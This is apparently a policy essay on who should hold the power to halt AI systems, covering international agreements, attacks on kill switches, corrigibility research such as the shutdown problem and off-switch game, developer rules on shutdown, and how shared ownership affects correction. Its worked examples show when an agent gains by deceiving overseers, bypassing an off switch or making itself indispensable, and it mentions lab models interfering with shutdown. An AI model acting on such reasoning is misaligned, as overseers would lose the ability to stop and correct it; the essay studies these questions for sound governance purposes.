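The British government's objection to a national switch is an argument for an international one. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Those subjects do not include a shared power to order a halt, so the compact would at first create expectations without appointing anyone to hold the emergency stop.

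Governments are unlikely to let a foreign body switch off their companies' models, since they have not given one that power even over nuclear reactors. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, countries adopted a convention that requires a government to warn others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders. But national authorities still decide whether to close a reactor, and the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot order them to do so.

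A similar agreement for AI could require each country to name an office that answers at any hour and can order halts in that country. If an agent in one country were attacking hospitals in another, the second country would at least know whom to call. The agreement could also require a warning before a halt that affects other countries. Foreign customers got no warning when the American order took Fable 5 offline in June. A stronger agreement could eventually use licensed chips to enforce a halt, but the chips would first have to exist and the countries would have to trust each other.

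### Attacks on the switch and the cost of using it

A stop holder's controls are an attractive target because anyone who seizes them can shut down every service they reach. In December 2015, hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distributors and used the companies' own remote controls to cut off about 225,000 customers. Members of Parliament expressed a similar fear about imported equipment in the debate on new clause 12, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The chair of the parliamentary committee on national security strategy warned that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of Chinese buses.

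An attacker who can fake a halt order by telephone does not need to break into the software. A host that receives an order to close a data centre should therefore call the minister's office back on a number it already has. The broadest halts could require confirmation from two people, while one person could still suspend a single agent. The company should also keep what it needs to restart, so that a false order causes only a temporary outage. The secure channel and the drills in new clause 12 would help with much of this.

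Even a genuine order can hurt people if a hospital or a power company depends on the system, especially if the order closes a whole data centre. The American bill requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether customers could be moved to a backup, but it does not require anyone to have a backup. New clause 12 requires data centres, but not their customers, to practise for a shutdown. A better law would require essential services to have a tested fallback before they depend on an AI system.

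The table compares the possible holders. The speeds are rough estimates, because most of these powers do not exist yet.

| Holder | Trigger | Reach | Speed | Check on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Homeland Security secretary (H.R. 9917) | A covered incident that has already happened | Large developers and resellers, but not private copies | Hours or days | Report to Congress, a request to reconsider, and the D.C. Circuit |
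| British minister (new clause 12 and the Lords version) | Reasonable belief that AI has helped to create a catastrophic risk | British data centres and, in the Lords version, widely used AI systems | Hours, if operators have rehearsed | Report to Parliament within seven days, and the courts |
| British minister (orders to customers) | A supplier's product could endanger national security | Essential services and their suppliers, if regulations name them | Days or weeks | Consultation, a published notice and an annual report |
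| AI Security Institute (Clement-Jones's proposal) | An advanced system breaks a safety standard and puts essential services at risk | Companies that provide or operate the system | Probably weeks | Appeals, under rules the minister would write |
| Company executive | Limits that the company sets beforehand | The company's own systems | Minutes | The board |
| Independent coordinator | An incident report or an agreed threshold | All member companies | Minutes or hours | Public standards and a regulator |
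| Developers acting together | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | Research and new releases | Days or weeks | An outside evaluator and competition law |
| Countries under an agreement | Whatever the agreement defines | Systems in the participating countries | Hours with a named contact in each country, otherwise much longer | Each government decides whether to act |

Several of these holders could share the power to stop the system. Company executives should handle most emergencies because they can act fastest and know their own systems best. A coordinator would be useful when harm spreads from one company to another, and a minister when a company refuses to stop. If they disagree, the safest general rule is that each may stop whatever is under their authority, and nobody may restart it unless whoever ordered the halt agrees. A hospital would need an exception, because a minister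 in London may not know that a ward can't monitor its patients without the system.

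## Does distributed ownership make AI systems harder to correct?

Anyone who orders a halt relies on the AI system not to resist it. Whether the system has a reason to resist depends partly on who can halt it and what they use that power for. Dividing ownership among several companies could therefore change the system's incentives as well as the companies' ability to act. To correct the system, someone also has to repair the model and get the repaired version to everyone who uses it.

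### The trouble with a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues, who defined corrigibility in 2015, reduced the problem to three steps. An agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent is built to maximize its score, which it earns by doing its task if nobody presses the button and by shutting down if somebody does.

It is hard to choose how many points a shutdown should earn. Suppose the task is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth 2, and the programmers are as likely to press the shutdown button as not. The agent can expect 6 points. If it deceives the programmers into not pressing, and loses 1 point for doing so, it gets 9. If shutting down is instead worth 20, the agent can expect 15 points, but it gets 20 if it provokes the programmers into pressing, perhaps by doing something harmful. Soares and colleagues proved that a low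 enough shutdown score always rewards manipulating the programmers into not pressing, and a high enough one always rewards manipulating them into pressing.

If both outcomes are worth 10, neither trick gains the agent anything. But an agent indifferent to its shutdown button has no reason to repair it when it breaks. Soares and colleagues knew of no scoring rule under which an agent would shut down when told to, have no incentive to prevent or provoke the order, build only agents that also obeyed it, and otherwise do its job well. They doubted that penalties for deception would help, since the agent would gain by finding a deception that the penalty did not cover. They compared such penalties to fitting a cooling element in a toaster that burns the bread.

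### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tried a different approach, in which the agent is unsure what people want. A robot works for one human and aims to benefit them, but only the human knows whether a proposed action would do so. The robot can take the action at once, bypassing the human's off switch. It can also switch itself off, which is worth zero, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

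Say that the payments agent finds what looks like a new invoice. With probability 0.8 it is new, and paying immediately earns the customer a discount worth 10 euros. With probability 0.2 it is a reminder for a bill the agent has already paid, and recovering the second payment will cost 20 euros. The options are worth, on average:

- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 euros
- waiting for a bookkeeper who can tell the two apart: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 euros

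Waiting is worth 4 euros more because the bookkeeper blocks only the bad payments. An agent whose goal is to protect the customer's money therefore gains by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds for any odds, provided the human decides rationally and the agent is uncertain.

Suppose the overseer is another organization. It also recognises reminders, but it blocks good payments at a rate *h* for reasons of its own. For example, a cloud company might pause the vendor's jobs to free its machines for a client that pays more. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − *h*) euros, which is more than 4 euros only if *h* is below 0.5. If the cloud company blocks 60% of good payments, waiting is worth 3.20 euros and the agent does better by bypassing it.

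The limit on needless halts is much lower for an agent that is usually right. If 99% of the invoices are new, acting is worth 9.70 euros and waiting 9.90, so a rate of needless halts above about 2% makes waiting the worse choice. As models improve, overseers will have to halt them needlessly less often to preserve this kind of incentive to wait.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the addition of a second human to later work, but the invoice example is easy to extend. Let any one of *n* overseers block a payment, let each miss a bad payment with probability *m*, and let them judge independently. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − h)^n − 4m^n euros. If each overseer misses 40% of bad payments, the results are:

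| Overseers | Each blocks 5% of good payments | Each blocks 20% of good payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 0.9 |

Acting alone is still worth 4 euros. When overseers rarely block good payments, adding a second is a clear improvement, and even ten are better than none. When each overseer blocks a fifth of good payments, every extra one makes waiting less valuable, and with three or more, the agent does better without asking. So the effect of adding organizations depends heavily on how often they halt the system for reasons unrelated to the danger.

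Today's language models don't make such calculations before each action, though in laboratory tests some have interfered with attempts to shut them down. But the companies that configure agents face much the same choice. If a supplier keeps interrupting a bank's agent for commercial reasons, the bank will probably set the agent to switch to another supplier automatically, and that setting will also prevent the supplier from halting the agent in a real emergency.

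### Overseers who know less than the agent

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows what the robot's action is worth. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) keeps that assumption. Chance picks the action's value, the human learns it, and the robot knows only the probabilities of the possible values. The assumption fits a bookkeeper who recognises a reminder, but not a cloud company that has never seen the invoice.

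*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows. It shows that even when the human is perfectly rational and shares the agent's goal, the agent sometimes does best by not deferring. For example, an agent may have read a supplier's email confirming that a bill is new, while the overseer would block the payment because it resembles an earlier one. Waiting for the overseer would then only lose the discount for paying early. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the agent defer less often. This problem tends to be severe in shared systems, because each company sees only its own part.

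People also make mistakes about their own interests. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes a human who signals a preference and a robot that estimates the human's values from the signal. If the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it remains uncertain, and even then it may not.

A more basic objection is that the agent may be uncertain about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that if programmers give such an agent a faulty description of what people might value, it can ignore a shutdown order, prevent one, press its own button, or build helpers that disobey. In an extreme example from earlier work by Soares and colleagues, an agent with the goal of maximizing people's inner satisfaction could be quite unsure which drugs satisfy them most and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging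 them. A shutdown button is meant for cases where everything else has failed, including the agent's idea of what its owners want. This is a good reason to keep the bank's payment block outside the model, where it works whatever the agent has learned.

With several owners, the agent also has to learn from people who may mislead it. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger and colleagues (2020) studied agents that serve many people at once, and warned that each person may misstate their preferences to influence the agent in their favor. For example, a cloud company that wants its machines back could report a danger that doesn't exist. Mathematics can't settle whose interests should prevail, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a governance choice. It also distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with a legitimate claim, from a submissive one, which follows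 anyone's instructions.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem more loosely than earlier work. It covers shutdown requests of any kind, not just a button press, and the right response depends on the circumstances. It also drops the rule against provoking a shutdown, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage one. For a system run by several organizations, the circumstances would have to include who is making the request.

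### Whose stop order counts?

Two developers have published rules that partly answer this question for their own models. In January 2026, *Claude's new constitution* introduced the document that Anthropic trains Claude on. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which it last revised on 29 October 2026.

Claude should give weight to instructions from three kinds of "principals": Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build on Anthropic's models) and users. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) says Claude must not undermine legitimate principals who adjust, retrain or shut down AI systems "as allowed given their role". When principals disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes "get the final say". Claude may object to an order to stop, and may refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, but it may not lie, sabotage the halt or copy itself elsewhere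 to escape it.

OpenAI's ranking is similar. The company sets the boundaries, developers (the businesses that build applications) direct their products within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the old one and found this chain of command essentially unchanged. A new section requires the model to actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report signs that oversight has failed. The model must not get around a prohibition by delegating the task, which matters for agents that use helpers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case.

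Both sets of rules therefore put the developer above the vendor and the vendor above the customer. Several conflicts in the bank's case are easy to settle on that basis:

| Who wants to stop | Who wants to continue | Likely result with either model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everyone else | The agent stops |
| The vendor | The customer's bookkeeper | The agent stops |
| The bookkeeper | The vendor | Unclear, though the agent should probably stop paying that customer's bills |

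Monday's case is the unclear one. Suppose the vendor has given the agent standing instructions to keep paying until the end of the month, and the bookkeeper types an order to stop. Anthropic's rules let an operator restrict what users can change, but according to *Understanding Principals*, an unofficial copy of the relevant chapter, users also have the right to decide matters within their own purview, which surely includes their company's own money. OpenAI's ranking on its own favours the vendor, but the new section on shutdown supports stopping. Common sense does too, since few vendors intend their agent to keep spending a customer's money after the customer has objected.

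Neither ranking gives the host a place of its own, and the bank's place depends on how it communicates with the model. If the bank helps write the standing instructions, it is in effect an operator. If its duty manager can only type into a conversation, little would lead the model to treat the manager differently from a customer. Yet the bank is the organization that answers to the financial regulator. Governments appear in Anthropic's rules only indirectly, as a source of regulation the company must obey.

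Askell and Carlsmith also say that Claude need not obey people who steal its weights or a group inside Anthropic that bypasses the official processes. This rule is sensible but hard to apply, because a model usually can't check who is typing. A thief would claim to be Anthropic, and a genuine emergency order might look like a trick. The more organizations have legitimate authority to stop a model, the more of them an attacker can impersonate. A stop order carried out by cancelling a credential avoids this problem, because it works whether or not the model can verify who sent it.

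### How shared ownership can weaken correction

Even a model that accepts every legitimate order can be corrected only if somebody gives the order. *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) argues that organizations give control away "one delegation at a time", rather than AI taking it from people, until nobody is in a position to refuse. By McKee's definition, an organization has control only if somebody can notice serious trouble, contest the decision behind it, halt the system and undo what went wrong. That person must also stand to lose something by staying silent.

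In the bank's case, no single person fits that description. The bookkeeper detects the problem, the bank can challenge the vendor, the vendor can stop the queue, and only the developer can reverse the update. Each split was reasonable when the companies made it, because the vendor writes better software than the bank and the developer trains better models than the vendor. But the engineers who know what the update changed never see the invoices, and those who do don't know there was an update. Similarly, in July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face each had only part of the information about the attack, and they took a week after it ended to combine what they knew.

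Distributed ownership also diffuses responsibility. The volunteer's dilemma predicts that each party will act less often when others could act instead, and teams of AI agents have shown a similar weakness. Unlike individual bystanders, each company can also excuse its inaction by pointing to a contract that assigns the job to someone else.

Dependence may be the most serious of these problems because it grows as a system succeeds. *Human Control* (2023) points out that even an agent that would obey every shutdown order can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable to the people who would give the order. The agent doesn't have to plan this, because a useful product becomes hard to withdraw once people build their work or habits around it.

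When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT the same day. Many users had built routines around GPT-4o, and some thought of it as a friend. They protested so strongly that within about a day the chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying customers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it reported that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

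This was a product change, not an emergency, and OpenAI could have held firm if it had thought GPT-4o dangerous. But OpenAI owned both the model and the product, so the episode shows that users' dependence on a model can delay its withdrawal even under a single owner. Shared ownership probably makes this problem worse. ChatGPT's users could only complain or cancel, while the thirty-one banks that use the payments agent have their own contracts, lawyers and customers, and the developer may not know they exist.

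Copies also make AI systems harder to correct. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and within days it restored the earlier version for everyone on ChatGPT. A developer cannot do that for a private copy run by a client. The client has to install the repaired version, and it may prefer to keep the faulty one, which it has already tested. A corrigible agent, meaning one that accepts correction, must ensure that any agent it builds accepts correction too. Companies could similarly agree that anyone who supplies a copy to another company must also pass on the duty to accept corrections.

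### How it can protect correction

All of this assumes that the single owner would want to correct the system. Askell and Carlsmith warn that a model which always submits to its developer is only as safe as the developer, and they count Anthropic itself among the groups that might misuse AI to seize power. They also observe that people who tried to take power illegitimately have historically needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. If one company owned the model, the machines, the product and the customer accounts, there would be no outside supplier who could refuse.

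Distributed ownership gives more organizations a chance to stop an AI system. The two best-known halts of the summer of 2026 came from outside the developer. Legal Theory Blog's *Perez on the Law of Stop* (2026) reproduces Perez's observation that neither relied on rules written for AI, since the US government used an export control and Hugging Face used its own defences. OpenAI had let its test continue in June, but Hugging Face had no test to finish and had strong reason to cut the connection.

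Outsiders can also ask questions that a company's own staff have stopped asking. A bank that buys an agent will want to know how to switch it off, if only because its regulator asks, and a vendor with thirty-one such clients will get the question from each of them. McKee wants every company to be able to say who outside it checks its decisions and what those reviewers can do if they disagree. What they can do matters more, because a reviewer who can only write a report offers little protection against an owner who has decided to carry on.

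Some evidence supports starting with a single party. McKee coded fifty older mechanisms of control and found that almost all began as one rule at one point, adopted by one party without waiting for the others. The payments agent fits this pattern, since the bank can set its own limit on duplicate payments right away without asking the vendor, the developer or either host.

### Interrupting a system and repairing it

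Shared ownership probably makes an AI system easier to interrupt and harder to repair. One willing party can interrupt the system if the harm has to pass through something that party controls, as when a bank refuses its own agent's payments. A repair, however, has to reach every copy. If five organizations each run the model and each has an independent 90% chance of installing a correction within a day, the chance that all five do so is only 59%.

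Whether extra owners make a system easier or harder to correct depends on the arrangement. They help when at least one of them can see the harm, controls a point the harm must pass through, and loses little by acting. The bank is in that position once the bookkeeper has called. Extra owners make correction harder when the party that sees the harm can't stop it, when copies are spread across companies that don't talk to each other, or when each owner halts the system so often for its own purposes that the others build ways around it. A single owner is better at repairing the system if it wants to.

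Figures on how long halts take are hard to compare. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops the output of any of the company's research workloads within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the control system fails, the models stop too. This is about as fast as a halt gets, and OpenAI could build the system because it runs all those workloads itself. To do the same for a model that several cloud companies resell, the developer would need each of them to connect its servers to the developer's control system.

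The 35 seconds are counted from when somebody decides, though, and most of the delay in the July breach came before that. OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the runs, even though everything happened within one company. Anthropic and its resellers, under pressure from a government order, withdrew Fable 5 everywhere in less time. The response times of cryptocurrency networks are relevant to how many people must agree, which is a separate question from how many organizations own the system.

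None of these figures isolates the effect of ownership, because the cases also differ in how visible the harm was, how much a halt would cost, what the law required and whether anybody had rehearsed one. Dangerous systems may attract more overseers, and simple ones may stay with a single owner, so comparing even a large number of incidents could give a misleading result. Companies also choose which halts to make public.

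A fair test would put the same fault into the same agent under different arrangements and separately time how long noticing, deciding, halting and repairing take. A vendor that sells one product both as a service it runs itself and as software that clients run in their own cloud accounts could do this in a drill with pretend payments. Publishing how long companies take to build a system and how long they take to check it, as McKee proposes, would help with the slower stages. For halts, it would be more useful to measure from when the first person anywhere in the chain notices the fault. A company that measures from its own decision to halt can report 35 seconds even if its client has been calling about the fault since Monday morning.
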